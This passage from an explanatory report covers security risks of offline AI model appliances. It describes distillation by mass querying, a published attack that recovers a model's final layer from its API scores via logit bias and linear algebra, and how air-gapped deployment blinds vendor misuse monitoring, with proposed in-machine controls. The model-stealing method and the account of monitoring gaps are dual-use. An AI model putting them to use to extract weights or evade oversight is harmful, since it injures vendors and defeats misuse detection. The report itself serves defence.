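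On a hosted service, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a full day's output for the same project would cost $4,320, and the vendor would see one account sending hundreds of thousands of systematic questions. On an appliance with a fixed price, the extra questions are free, and the machine is probably idle at night anyway. An air-gapped customer could run it at full capacity for a month without the vendor seeing the volume or content of the questions.

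Distillation trains a new model on the original's answers, without access to its weights, so the new model is likely to be weaker on anything the questions didn't cover. The thief also needs a decent model to start from and has to pay for the training. A vendor can make the answers less useful for training by returning only the model's conclusions, without its full reasoning. The vendor's software does this inside the protected virtual machine, so the customer can't turn it off. But a model that does most of what the original does may be good enough for a competitor, who can train one without opening the appliance.

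### Recovering weights from answers

Queries can sometimes reveal actual weights too. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of commercial models through their ordinary public interface. They exploited the shape of a model's final step. The model reduces everything it has read to a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a table W to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

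z = W h

V is far larger than d, so the scores can't vary freely. Take a toy model with d = 2 and three possible words, whose scores are a, b and a + b. Somebody who collects a few answers will notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two, and can conclude that two numbers determine all three scores. With a real model, the attacker collects more than d full lists of scores and puts them side by side in a table, which has d independent columns. Standard linear algebra then gives W multiplied by an unknown d × d table, which is as close to W as the scores alone allow.

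OpenAI's interface returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. The team could work out the complete list of scores by raising tokens in turn until each appeared among the most likely. They recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that d was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published a similar method the same month, and estimated d for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 4,096.

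OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and the attack no longer works in that form. It also recovered only the last layer, which would hold about 0.2 per cent of the weights in a model with d = 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 229 billion weights. Work on complete extraction has concentrated on much smaller networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) recovered an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights, but their method needs precise numerical outputs and a simple activation function that makes the network's output bend at sharp corners. No published attack has recovered a whole production language model from its answers.

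An attacker can query an appliance without limit or monitoring, so the vendor should settle the interface before delivery. The safe choice is to return only text, with no token probabilities and no control over individual token scores. Google's connected server offers a chat interface and a list of available models, according to Google Cloud. A vendor can fix a weakness in a hosted model's interface by changing its own servers, as OpenAI did, but an air-gapped appliance keeps the weakness until someone brings in an update.

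### What the vendor loses when it cannot watch

Besides watching for distillation, vendors of hosted models look for people using a model to write malicious software, run frauds or research weapons, and can close their accounts. They also improve their filters for everyone by studying failed and successful attempts to get round the model's refusals.

A vendor loses all of this when the model runs offline. If an employee finds a prompt that defeats the model's refusals, the prompt keeps working and the vendor may never find out. Customers can monitor their own staff, and banks and ministries often have to. This works well against a rogue employee, perhaps better than monitoring by a distant vendor, because the customer knows what its staff are supposed to be doing. It doesn't help when the organisation itself is the misuser, such as a government agency that wants the model for something the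 vendor forbids, because the air gap prevents the vendor, the only outside observer, from seeing the misuse.

The connected offerings give a vendor a partial view. On the Gemini server, logging is always on. Google Cloud lists measurements that include requests, distinct users, tokens in and out, and the identity, temperature and power draw of each GPU. These are counts and timings, without the text of prompts. They would be enough to detect the nine-day distillation run above, since a handful of users would be producing hundreds of millions of tokens a day. But they go to the customer's own Google Cloud project, and only after the customer grants the necessary permissions. Google has not said publicly whether its staff check them for signs of misuse.

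Claude in AI Factories gives Anthropic less than that, going by what the companies have published. Amazon writes that model providers have no access to customer content. It does not say whether Anthropic receives usage totals, or whether AWS runs automatic checks for abuse inside the building.

Some of the lost monitoring can move into the machine. The vendor can build these controls into the software image, where the customer can't alter them without failing attestation:

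- A filter can screen questions and answers with a second, smaller model. It works offline, at the cost of some computing power, but it knows only the tricks that were known when it shipped.
- A daily limit can cap how much the model writes. If the appliance above stopped at 100 million tokens a day, the 4-billion-token set would take 40 days instead of nine.
- A licence can name the permitted users and expire. AWS gives similar advice to model owners whose customers run models in protected virtual machines, recommending control over who may call the model, a record of usage and a way to revoke permission.
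- A sealed log can record totals, with each entry containing a fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain.

A token limit has to allow legitimate work, and a large organisation on a busy day may need more tokens than someone slowly collecting outputs to train a copy of the model. The count also has to be protected from tampering. If it is stored in a file on the customer's drives, an administrator can reset it by restoring an earlier copy each morning. It therefore has to be kept in hardware with a counter that can only increase, such as a security chip on the board or the module that protects the model key.

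A log helps only if the vendor can read it, so the vendor can make its next delivery depend on access, for instance by refusing to renew an expiring key until the customer hands over the sealed totals. Customers that bought an air-gapped machine to keep outsiders from seeing their work may agree to share daily token counts, but they are much less likely to share what their staff asked. Without a record of those queries, the vendor can spot heavy use but can't tell distillation from heavy translation work.
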